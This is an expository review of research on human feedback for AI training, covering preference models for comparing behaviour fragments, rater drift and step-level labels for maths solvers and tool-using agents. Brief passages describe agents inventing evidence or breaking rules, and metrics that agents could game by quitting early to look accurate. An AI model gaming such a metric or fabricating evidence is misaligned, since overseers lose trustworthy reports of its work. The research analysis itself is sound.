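Little work from 2025 or 2026 directly tests whether people change their feedback because a particular learner has improved. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful study for separating standards from forecasts. Sixty people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push it onto the right course whenever they chose. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for some participants and 75% for others.

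Wang and colleagues found that people were readier to correct the competent arm than the unreliable one. The researchers had predicted the reverse, and someone forecasting from the arms' records would also be quicker to correct the unreliable arm, expecting it to fail. People made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the competent arm's successful attempts and 2.0% of the unreliable arm's. They missed 2.8% of the competent arm's failures and 11.3% of the unreliable arm's. When the arm's movements did not disguise its target, they also corrected the competent arm earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the competent arm and gave the other the benefit of the doubt. That fits judging by a moving standard better than forecasting, though people may also have held back to save effort, since the unreliable arm needed correcting three times as often. Neither arm improved during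 the study.

Standards can also rise when the thing being judged stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They included only fixed model versions. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Voters judged whole answers rather than steps, but the results suggest that a judge's standard can come from experience of other systems as well as from the learner's own past.

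Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, propose a remedy for such drift during training. They suspected that trainers reward exploration early on and later expect progress towards the goal. In recordings of 50 people training agents in three games, they found that near-identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times. The agents' improvement may have caused this, but fatigue or inattention could equally explain it. Their method compares scores only within five-second windows, in which the trainer's standard should hardly change, and learns which behaviour the trainer preferred. With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on cognitive tests, it did better in all three games than a method that learned from the raw scores. With all 50, it did slightly worse than that method in one game.

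Comparing scores within a window removes a standard that both scores share, but not the trainer's assumption about what the agent will do next, because that assumption can raise one score and lower the other.

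## The delivery van: what people assume when they compare fragments of behaviour

Many developers collect comparisons instead of scores. They show a person two fragments of behaviour, each a few steps long, and ask which is better. An algorithm then searches for a rule that gives every step a number and under which the person's choices would have been likely. This rule is called a *reward function*. The developers then train an agent to collect as much reward as it can. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, and OpenAI used a version of it to tune ChatGPT.

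The algorithm needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Because a fragment usually stops before the task is over, the formula must also specify how much people consider what would happen next. Nearly all the early work assumed that people ignore it. In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested this assumption on people who had learned to drive a delivery van in a simple computer game.

### Three accounts of a choice

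The main accounts differ in how they score a fragment, but they all turn two scores into a probability in the same way:

P(the rater picks fragment 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. For a fragment that starts in state s₀, earns the rewards r₀ to r_{T−1} and ends in state s_T, the three scores are:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}

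negated regret = −Σₜ [V∗(sₜ) − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ)]

bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} + V(s_T)

Partial return counts only the reward inside the fragment. The second account, which Knox and colleagues proposed, adds up the regret of each step and therefore assumes an optimal continuation. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed the third in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Its last term, V(s_T), is the reward the rater expects after the fragment ends. The V has no star because the rater may be imagining a perfect agent, a clumsy one, or a world that works differently from the real one.

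If nothing is left to chance, the value of an action is its reward plus the value of the next state. The values of the states in the middle of the fragment then cancel, leaving

regret = V∗(s₀) − [r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} + V∗(s_T)]

This is the best result possible at the start, minus what the fragment earned and the best that can still follow.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two fragments of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall and is about to crash when the fragment ends. In the other, the car starts out in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash deducts 100 points, a scrape deducts 5 and nothing else affects the score.

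| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible result at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Reward inside the fragment (partial return) | 0 | −5 |
| Best possible result from the end onwards | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, if the rater expects the crash | −100 | −5 |

A rater who went by partial return would choose the car heading for the wall 99.3% of the time, because it has not hit anything yet. A rater who went by regret would favour the escape, as would one who went by bootstrapped return and expected the crash. If a rater using bootstrapped return thought the driver still had room to brake, they would put the value of that car's final state at 0 and choose the car heading for the wall.

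Regret and bootstrapped return can also disagree when the rater foresees everything correctly, because regret measures how well the car was driven from where it started, while bootstrapped return measures how things turn out. A third fragment might begin when the crash is already unavoidable and include the crash. Its regret would be zero, since the driver had no better option, but its bootstrapped return would be −100.

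### Driving lessons and 1,812 choices

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin gave back $1, while a roadblock cost another $1. Coins stayed in place after the van collected them, but they could at most cancel the cost of the road, so driving in circles never made a profit. A van that tried to enter a house or leave the grid stayed where it was and still paid for the road surface.

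Participants practised on small maps that introduced one or two rules at a time, then drove two rounds on the map used in the test. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of fragments. They could choose either fragment, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. The researchers also removed people who did badly on questions about the rules, and anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Under both partial return and regret, that choice is a serious mistake, so removing those people should not favour either account. After these exclusions, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

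The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate what each account predicted for every pair. They measured the errors by cross-entropy loss, which is larger when an account gives a low probability to the choice a person made. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. On choices that weren't used to fit each account's single scaling factor, partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the observed choice. Both percentages look low partly because no account can do better than 0.69 on a pair that someone called "same", but regret still leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained.

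A second test held the difference in partial return constant. People tended to choose the fragment that had improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. This is good evidence that people consider what could happen after a fragment ends.

The evidence that people assume an *optimal* continuation is weaker. The study compared optimal values with no future values, and a rater who imagined a sensible but imperfect driver would probably rank most endings in a similar order. Knox and colleagues had deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most cells. Participants also saw isolated fragments, with no record of how the van usually drove, so they had little basis for predicting what it would do next. They had just been driving it themselves and may have imagined taking over.

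### Learning to drive from the choices

The researchers next tested whether a better account of people's choices leads to better driving. They split the preferences at random into equal batches and learned a reward function from each batch under each account. They then computed the best driving policy for each learned reward function and scored that policy using the true rewards.

Learning under the regret account takes more computation because every guess about the rewards implies a different best route. Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance and calculated how much brick, how many coins and so on each would encounter from every cell. For any guessed rewards, they could then quickly work out the total future reward under each policy and use roughly the highest total as the optimal value.

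With batches of about 180 preferences or more, both accounts always produced near-optimal driving (at least 90% of the way from random to optimal). With batches of roughly 18 to 90, the regret account did so more often. Its advantage in average earnings was statistically significant except at the smallest batch size. The regret account also did better at every dataset size in 100 simulated games where the same account was used to generate the preferences and to learn from them.

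These results include a second round of data collection, done only to help the partial return account. Without it, the policies learned under partial return drove worse than a van moving at random.

### Why partial return can miss the goal

The second round was necessary because, under partial return, choices between fragments of equal length cannot distinguish some reward functions that call for opposite behaviour. Suppose every move loses 1 point and the learner wrongly adds 2 points to every move. Every three-move fragment then scores 6 points more, so the difference between any two stays the same, and so does the predicted choice. But each move now gains a point, so the best policy is to avoid the destination forever. In the second round, one fragment in each pair reached the end of the game in fewer moves than the other, so the added points do not cancel and people's choices can reveal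 the mistake.

When outcomes depend on chance, comparing partial returns can also fail to show which action is better. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins 11 points half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The risky action is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize is 9 instead of 11, the risky action is worth −0.5 and the safe one is better. With either prize, a rater who always picks the higher partial return prefers a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, so even an unlimited number of comparisons would not show whether the agent should take the risk.

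The preferences of a rater who judges by regret reveal whether the risky or the safe choice is better. If the prize is 11, this rater prefers both risky fragments to the safe one and is indifferent between the win and the loss, because both came from the same good decision. If the prize is 9, the rater prefers the safe fragment to either risky one.

Under partial return, random errors can in principle reveal whether the prize is 11 or 9. If raters erred exactly as the formula predicts, they would choose the win over safety 99.998% of the time with a prize of 11 and 99.988% of the time with a prize of 9. Enough choices would separate these two rates, but only if people's errors followed the formula to that precision.

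Knox and colleagues prove that regret has no such gaps when a rater compares every pair of possible fragments of a given length infinitely often. A fragment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked fragments show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the rater's choices must therefore have the same optimal policies as the true one.

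The proof requires a rater who can already recognise the best actions. This assumption is reasonable for someone who has spent a few minutes steering a van around sheep, but less reasonable when developers want an AI system to find better plans than people can.

### When the rater has the wrong map

Marklund and Van Roy show what goes wrong when the rater is mistaken about what happens next. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach treasure quickly, but the rater may believe the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

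One row of eight cells is enough to see the effect. The treasure, worth 10 points, is in the eighth cell, the robot is in the second, and each move costs 1 point. Fragment A is one move to the left and fragment B is two moves to the right. Their bootstrapped returns depend on the rater's belief:

| What the rater believes | Fragment A (left) | Fragment B (right) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left edge is a dead end | −1 + (10 − 7) = 2 | −2 + (10 − 4) = 4 | B |
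| The grid wraps around | −1 + (10 − 1) = 8 | −2 + (10 − 4) = 4 | A |

Suppose the edge is really a dead end, but the rater believes it wraps around and so chooses A. A learner that uses the regret account and has the true layout assumes the rater knows it too. It can explain the choice only by inferring that the rater values something at the left end of the row. An agent trained on that inference pushes against the left wall instead of fetching the treasure.

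Under the bootstrapped account, the learner fits the rewards and the rater's expectations separately. When two fragments end in the same cell, the rater's expectations about what follows cancel out, so the choice depends only on the rewards inside the fragments. The learner can then infer the expectations from choices between fragments with different endings. It would find that the rater expects reward to follow from the left edge but gives no reward for being there. The agent can discard this mistaken expectation and plan with the rewards and the true map.

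### What the Alignment Theorem assumes and proves

Marklund and Van Roy call their main result the Alignment Theorem. It rests on two assumptions about the rater:

1. Some reward function captures the rater's preferences among complete, never-ending futures, including gambles between them.
2. The rater prefers one fragment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. They imagine the same agent and the same laws of nature in both cases, and they expect the fragment's effects to fade, so that how often each state occurs in the long run does not depend on how things began.

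The theorem then has two parts. First, there is a pair of a reward function and a value function whose bootstrapped returns reproduce all the rater's choices between fragments. Second, in every such pair, the reward function also gives the rater's true preferences among complete futures. Both parts hold even if what the rater imagines is completely wrong.

The proof constructs one such reward function by taking the rater's true rewards and subtracting from each the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run. A false belief can change this average, but subtracting the same amount from every step of a task that never ends does not change which future is best, so the error does no harm.

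The requirement that effects fade excludes a rater who thinks that one wrong move could trap the robot in a pit forever, and people may care most about mistakes of that kind. The theorem also covers only what exact preferences would determine, not how many comparisons a learner needs.

Marklund and Van Roy studied this with simulated raters on a 5-by-5 grid. Two raters wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one of them believed it could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the researchers had removed pairs of fragments that ended in the same cell. Such pairs sped up learning, most of all when the raters' expectations varied widely from cell to cell.

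Bootstrapped learning also has a weakness, which appears when Marklund and Van Roy combine each way of choosing with each way of learning. The table shows whether the learner recovers the rater's goal from unlimited data. In the two regret rows, the learner knows how the world works.

| How the rater chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
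|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

If raters judge each step by its regret, a false belief affects the score of every step, not just the value of the ending. The learner then has no way to separate the belief from the rewards. The bootstrapped account therefore protects against false beliefs only if people keep beliefs and rewards separate when they choose, as its formula assumes. Marklund and Van Roy ran no experiments with people to test this.

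### Mistaking advantage for reward

In a 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues offer an explanation for why systems built on partial return have worked so well, even if it describes people poorly. Partial return and negated regret both add up one number per step. If a developer assumes partial return but the raters judge by regret, the developer will therefore fit optimal advantages to the raters' choices and mistake those advantages for rewards.

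With exact advantages, the mistake is harmless. Optimal advantages are never above zero, so the highest possible total is zero, and only an optimal policy achieves it. In the bug example, an agent that maximised the sum would restructure and follow up carefully, which is also the best plan under the true reward. Learning is also faster, because each advantage already includes the action's later consequences.

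Learned advantages contain errors, which matter when an agent can return to a state it has already visited. If the advantages around some loop add up to slightly more than zero, an agent that treats them as rewards can circle forever instead of finishing the task. If they add up to less than zero around every loop, the agent will try to end the task even when it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 training runs on small simulated games. They compared agents that added up the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Extending fragments past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for every extra step, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Taking the action with the highest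 number avoids the problem, but the developer must then be confident that the numbers are advantages.

The follow-up also reinterprets how developers tuned chatbots such as ChatGPT. Raters compared single replies, and the developers trained the model to maximise each reply's learned score, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This procedure is hard to justify if raters judge replies by partial return, but it makes sense if they judge by regret, because the score is then an optimal advantage that already accounts for the rest of the conversation. This would explain why the procedure works, but it assumes that raters consider how the conversation could best continue, which the study did not test.

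### Teaching raters which future to consider

Developers can also try to get people to choose in ways that fit the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this, mostly in the delivery game.

First, they displayed either the partial return or the regret of each fragment while people chose, without telling them to use it. With about 40 people in each group, choices shifted clearly towards the displayed measure compared with a control group. The method is only a demonstration, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.

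Second, they taught people to calculate either partial return or regret themselves. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training made choices fit the intended account better. The researchers then trained new groups in the delivery game and tested them in an unfamiliar spaceship game. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret while also learning a second game was too tiring, and participants' own reports of how well they could focus support this. Regret training also had less room to improve choices, since untrained people's choices already fitted the regret account better than the trained group's choices fitted partial return.

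The third variation changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no reliable effect in the ordinary game.

A version of the game with random tunnels separated good decisions from good luck. In this version, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider where the van ended up, luck included. Instead, people's choices moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

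The experiments on changing the question and on training used very small groups. The statistical tests treated hundreds of answers as separate observations, although only nine or ten people gave them, so the significance levels probably overstate the evidence. Filtering out participants may also have made the groups less comparable. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

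Closer agreement between people's choices and a formula did not always produce a better agent, either. Training people in partial return led to poor reward functions in the delivery game, while training them in regret improved the reward functions learned in the spaceship game even though it had not measurably changed their choices. The firmest result comes from the display experiment, which had the largest groups and showed that screen design partly determines what raters consider.

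### SP3O: assuming the agent carries on as it is

None of these accounts specifically assumes the agent's own continuation. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose one that does. They argue that a rater may not know the optimal policy but can watch how an agent behaves and extrapolate. For a fragment of L steps, their score is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2) r_{L−1} + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L, a_L)

Here γ is again the discount factor, and Q̂ is the rater's estimate of Qπ for the last step, where π is the policy that produced the fragment. The estimate can be wrong by up to ν. This is in effect a bootstrapped return in which the rater imagines the agent continuing to follow π.

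The first step of the bug example shows how much the accounts can differ. Neither opening earns any reward by itself. p is how often the rater expects a careful follow-up.

| Account | Restructure | Patch | Preferred fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Negated regret | 0 | −0.35 | Restructure |
| Bootstrapped return | 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) | 0.60 | Restructure if p is above about 0.59 |
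| SP3O, with an accurate rater | 0.355 | 0.60 | Patch |

SP3O is also a training algorithm, but it doesn't use a reward function. It collects several judgements of each pair of fragments, converts the share of votes for each fragment into a difference in scores, and uses the differences to adjust the policy. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with accurate scores, fragments from the current policy give the same direction of improvement as complete runs. The proof relies on the value of the last step under that policy, because the effect of a small change in behaviour depends on what the agent will do afterwards. COACH, the algorithm from the virtual dog study, also needs its trainers to predict what the agent will do later.

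The length of the fragments involves a compromise. If the rater can view N steps in total, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

The first term grows with L, because longer fragments mean fewer of them. The second shrinks, because the rater's forecast covers a more distant and more heavily discounted future. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 cuts the weight on the rater's error from 0.96 to 0.61 but roughly triples the first term. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the number of steps the rater could view, as the formula predicts.

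Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that learn without a reward model, on three simulated robots. For each robot, SP3O outperformed all three methods on the longest tasks with at least one of the three fragment lengths they tried. They also trained a language model to produce less toxic text by comparing individual sentences. As the passages got longer, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while two other methods slowed down.

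All the raters were simulated, however, and none of them had to forecast anything. For the robots, the program filled in Q̂ with the rewards from the rest of the recorded run. Averaged over many runs, these rewards approximate the value of the agent's own continuation, but for any one fragment they reflect what actually happened next, which a person judging the fragment would not have seen. In the language task, a toxicity classifier scored each sentence separately, with no estimate of what would follow. The experiments support training on short fragments, but they do not show whether people can predict an imperfect agent's next steps well enough to supply the scores that SP3O needs.

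## Step labels written by people, from mathematics to tool use

Raters who compare fragments of behaviour have to imagine what happens after each fragment ends. Many developers instead ask people a narrower question, whether a single step is right. In mathematics, a reader can usually answer by checking a line against the lines above it. The question is harder for an agent that searches the web, runs commands or serves customers, because a sensible action may achieve nothing and the agent may correct a mistake later.

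### PRM800K and the first mistake

The best-known step labels written by people come from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which compared process reward models, trained on step labels, with outcome reward models, trained only on final answers. A version of GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of hard competition problems, and people labelled the steps. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

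Raters chose between three labels:

- Positive: the step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and it moves the solution forward.
- Neutral: the step meets the same standards but makes no progress.
- Negative: anything else, including errors and steps that are too hard to check.

The raters knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one route. For about 95% of the labels, they went through a finished solution step by step and stopped at the first step they rated negative.

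One of the problems is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The model's solution has 16 steps. The rater marked the first two, which restate the problem and suggest factorising both numbers, as neutral. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵, and the rater marked it as negative and stopped there. The next ten steps correctly factorise 20!, and the one after that correctly explains how to combine the two factorisations. The last two steps combine them and arrive at 320,000 instead of 40,000.

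To score those ten steps, a rater would have to assume something about what the solver does next. A solver that went back and corrected the third step could keep all ten and redo only the last two. One that never noticed the mistake would follow them to a wrong answer. This problem doesn't arise before the first mistake, because every earlier line is sound and the rater only has to check whether the next one is too.

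Lightman and colleagues had practical reasons for stopping the labels at the first mistake. On a wrong solution, step labels then add only the location of that mistake to what a final-answer label reveals, which keeps the comparison between the two kinds of training simple. When there is no answer to check against, finding the first mistake also takes a rater about as much work as deciding whether the whole solution is correct.

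An earlier rule did consider what could happen after a step. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), Uesato and colleagues in 2022 counted a step as a significant error if its reasoning was wrong or if the solver could no longer reach the right answer without revising it. The second condition assumes that the solver continues as well as possible but never goes back. OpenAI's raters also had to look ahead, but only a short way. They had to decide whether a step made progress and reject steps that led to an immediately obvious dead end, but a plausible idea that failed later could still earn a positive label.

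To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had each model pick one per problem. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, multiplied these probabilities, and picked the solution with the highest product. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two models were trained on different solutions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the labels. In a smaller experiment, models were trained on identical solutions, with the large process reward model supplying the labels instead of human raters, and step labels still did better. All the solutions in these tests were finished, so the models did not have to assume how a solution would continue, and the tests do not show whether the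 same labels could help a solver choose its next step.

### When the solver corrects itself

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, defend the first-error rule by changing what the label describes. They agree that correctness becomes ill-defined for single steps after a mistake, so they label everything up to a given step instead. If the first three steps of a solution contain a mistake, so does every longer portion that starts from the beginning. They contrast this with labels from repeated completions, in which a step's score depends on what comes after it. Because their labels can never return to "correct" after a mistake, they cannot record a repair. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main argument and address it in an appendix.

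The rule is still standard in tests of process reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues use ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first mistake, if there was one. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same marks to score every step, counting all steps after the first mistake as wrong, but acknowledges that real reasoning may not work that way.

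Newer reasoning models often recover from mistakes, because they reread their work, notice errors and try other approaches. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three published process reward models on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the solver had made a mistake and then corrected it. The table gives the share of solutions that each model recognised as correct.

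| Process reward model | No mistakes | Mistake, then repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The first-error rule cannot explain the whole drop, because the MathShepherd model did worst and its training labels came from a model that repeatedly finished the work from each step, not from people looking for the first mistake. Multiplying step scores can also penalize a solution that repairs a mistake. Suppose a model gives nine steps a 98% chance each of being correct, and gives one mistake, later repaired, a 5% chance. The product is 0.04. A solution with ten doubtful steps at 80% each has a product of 0.11, so it ranks higher.

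Yang and colleagues replace the first-error rule with two others. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. Both rules depend on earlier steps, so applying them requires no forecasting. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the steps, and people who checked a sample judged 96.3% of it accurate.

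The labels after the first mistake helped only a little. Yang and colleagues trained one model on all the labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first mistake. Each model then chose among 64 solutions to each test problem. The model trained on all the labels was right on 79.2% of 500 MATH problems and seven of 30 harder contest problems, compared with 78.0% and six for the other model. When the researchers added solutions to the cut-off training set until both sets had the same number of labels, the models tied on MATH, and the model trained on cut-off solutions got five contest problems right, compared with seven for the other. The extra labels seem mainly to make each solution more useful for training.

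Neither the first-error rule nor its replacement distinguishes a mistake the solver would soon have corrected from one that ruins the solution. That difference matters more when the agent's actions affect things beyond the text it writes.

### Labelling agents that use tools

Unlike a line of algebra, an email can't be taken back once an agent has sent it. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for agents that use tools such as search engines, command lines and customer databases. Five language models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted the same 200 tasks. Some tasks required combining facts from several documents or researching a question on the web. Others required calling software functions or serving a customer under a company's rules. This produced 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps, where a step is one message from the agent, including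 any tool calls.

The labels are:

- +1 if the step is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by reading a tool's output properly, narrowing down the answer or correcting an earlier mistake.
- 0 if the step is reasonable but has little or no effect, such as a repeated plan or a valid link that fails to load.
- −1 if the step is wrong or harmful, for example if the agent invents evidence, breaks a rule or keeps repeating an action that has already failed.

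PRM800K's neutral label covers correct statements that add nothing. Fan and colleagues' neutral label, 0, also covers attempts that fail. Agents often have to try something to learn which pages will load or what a database will accept, and Fan and colleagues did not want to penalise them for that.

Under their rules, every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it.

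Suppose a user asks an agent for the title of a novelist's first book and the population of the town where she was born. A biography says she was born in Marlow and grew up in Henley.

| Step | What the agent does | With spreading | Each step by itself | First-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the biography | +1 | +1 | Correct |
| 2 | Opens a linked interview, which fails to load | 0 | 0 | Correct |
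| 3 | Notes that she was born in Henley | −1 | −1 | First error |
| 4 | Looks up Henley's population and reads it correctly | −1 | +1 | No label |
| 5 | Finds the title of her first book | +1 | +1 | No label |
| 6 | Rereads the biography and changes the town to Marlow | +1 | +1 | No label |
| 7 | Looks up Marlow's population | +1 | +1 | No label |
| 8 | Gives both answers | +1 | +1 | No label |

At step 4, the agent reads the right figure for the wrong town. A rater can see this from step 3 without knowing how the run ends, so the spreading rule, like Yang and colleagues' version, needs only the history. The repair at step 6 gets +1, but the two earlier marks of −1 remain, even though the mistake only made the run slightly longer.

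Fan and colleagues also had language models label the runs. They showed the models the whole run and, in the prompt, told them to judge each step only by what the agent knew at the time. But they also let the models give 0 to a false statement that the agent never relies on afterwards. Applying this exception requires reading the rest of the run, so the label depends on what the agent does later. If the agent had noted the wrong birthplace and never used it, step 3 could get 0 instead of −1 for the same mistake.

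### How well people and models agree

Two experts labelled each run separately and gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because most steps are +1. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, which means the experts achieved about three quarters of the agreement possible beyond chance. This kappa implies a chance agreement of about 53%. The experts settled their remaining differences by discussion.

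Both experts could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, and both could have pushed them towards the same answers. To check this, a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without the models' suggestions, and their labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of the steps. The suggestions may explain some of the five-point difference, but the two percentages are not quite comparable, because the new group was compared with labels that the first experts had agreed on after discussion. The experts often overruled the models, whose suggestions matched the final labels on only 67% to 72% of the steps.

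Fan and colleagues then tested 20 language models as judges. The best, a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched 81.6% of the human labels. This is less impressive given that a judge who marked every step +1 would match about 63%, based on the share of each label in the dataset. Several of the smaller models did worse than that.

The same Gemini model identified the first mistake, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of the runs. A judge can notice a problem late in a run, label the remaining steps correctly and still miss the first mistake. On the longest quarter of the runs, judges' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points in labeling steps and by 11 to 22 points in finding the first mistake.

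A failed run does not always contain a clear first mistake. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded judges only for a correct verdict on the whole run, and three small models still became better at locating first mistakes in AgentProcessBench, by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. The gains were smaller than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail by omitting something, gathering too little evidence or exploring without result, and such runs may have no single step that is clearly invalid.

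### Neutral steps depend on what follows

Judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked +1. Fan and colleagues explain that the usefulness of such a step may become clear only later, for instance when the agent uses or ignores a page it retrieved. Someone who labels the step from the history alone has to guess. These errors hardly affect the overall scores, because only about 5% of the steps are neutral.

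The opposite mistake occurs in data analysis. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested process reward models on agents that write code to answer questions about data files. Such an agent may guess the name of a column, get an error message and then look up the right name. The models often gave these steps low scores, even in runs that ended with the correct answer. They also gave good scores to code that ran without an error but produced a wrong result, such as a map missing one of the zones the agent claimed to have drawn. Using these models' scores to choose among several runs worked no better than taking the most common answer.

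Qiu and colleagues trained a replacement, DataPRM, that can run code to check a step and treats mistakes the agent can still correct differently from those it can't. To call a mistake correctable, a rater must have some idea of what the agent could do next, much as under Uesato and colleagues' definition. PRM800K's raters could mostly ignore what came next. Even if a mistake is correctable, this particular agent may not correct it.

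Other researchers use no middle label. For *SeekJudge* (2026), people marked about 5,000 steps as correct or incorrect. The steps came from agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Only about 500 were incorrect, so a judge that approved everything would be right 90% of the time. The paper therefore scores judges by how well they find the errors. Two labels are easier to define, but raters have to mark a harmless failed attempt as either correct or incorrect.

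### Does it help to spread the blame?

Fan and colleagues compared the normal spreading rule with a version in which a judge assessed each step by itself. For each web research task, the judge received eight runs, kept those it judged successful and used its step labels to choose one. The table shows how often the chosen run had the right answer.

| Judge | With spreading | Each step by itself |
|---|---|---|
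| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, not reasoning | 49.1% | 52.8% |

They suggest that spreading helps when a judge can reliably trace which steps depend on a mistake. This is plausible, because a judge that wrongly reports an early mistake may then mark a series of good steps as bad. But the evidence is thin. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 53 tasks, so without the rule the first judge lost seven tasks, the second lost three, and the third gained two.

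### Why agents that give up look better

Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making further mistakes.

Suppose two agents each take three correct steps and then make a mistake. The first gives up, so three of its four steps are correct (75%). The second takes four more steps that rely on the mistake, notices and corrects it in the next step, and finishes the task in two more. Only six of its 11 steps are correct (55%), even though it succeeds and the first agent doesn't. Without the spreading rule, some of the four dependent steps could count as correct, and the gap would shrink or reverse.

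The share of correct steps is calculated only from steps the agent took, so an agent that stops too soon is not penalized for the work it left undone. A trainer who rewarded this share could teach agents to quit as soon as a task becomes difficult. Fan and colleagues recommend first-error accuracy as a fairer measure because it does not depend on how long a run continues after a mistake. However, first-error accuracy measures how well a judge finds mistakes, so comparing agents still requires checking how often they complete the task.

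### The exact value of looking something up

Under AgentProcessBench's criteria, a step that gathers information can earn +1 if it reduces uncertainty. The information's value depends on what the agent still has time to do with it. *Choosing What to Observe* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents tests in which this value can be calculated exactly.

In their main example, an agent sees a blurred form and can zoom in on a limited number of regions. A routing field shows which of two price tables applies. Suppose each table holds one of two equally likely answers and the routing field is equally likely to point to either table. The value of a read comes from backward induction, with the number of remaining reads, b, as part of the state:

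V₀ = the chance that the agent's best guess is right, given what it has read

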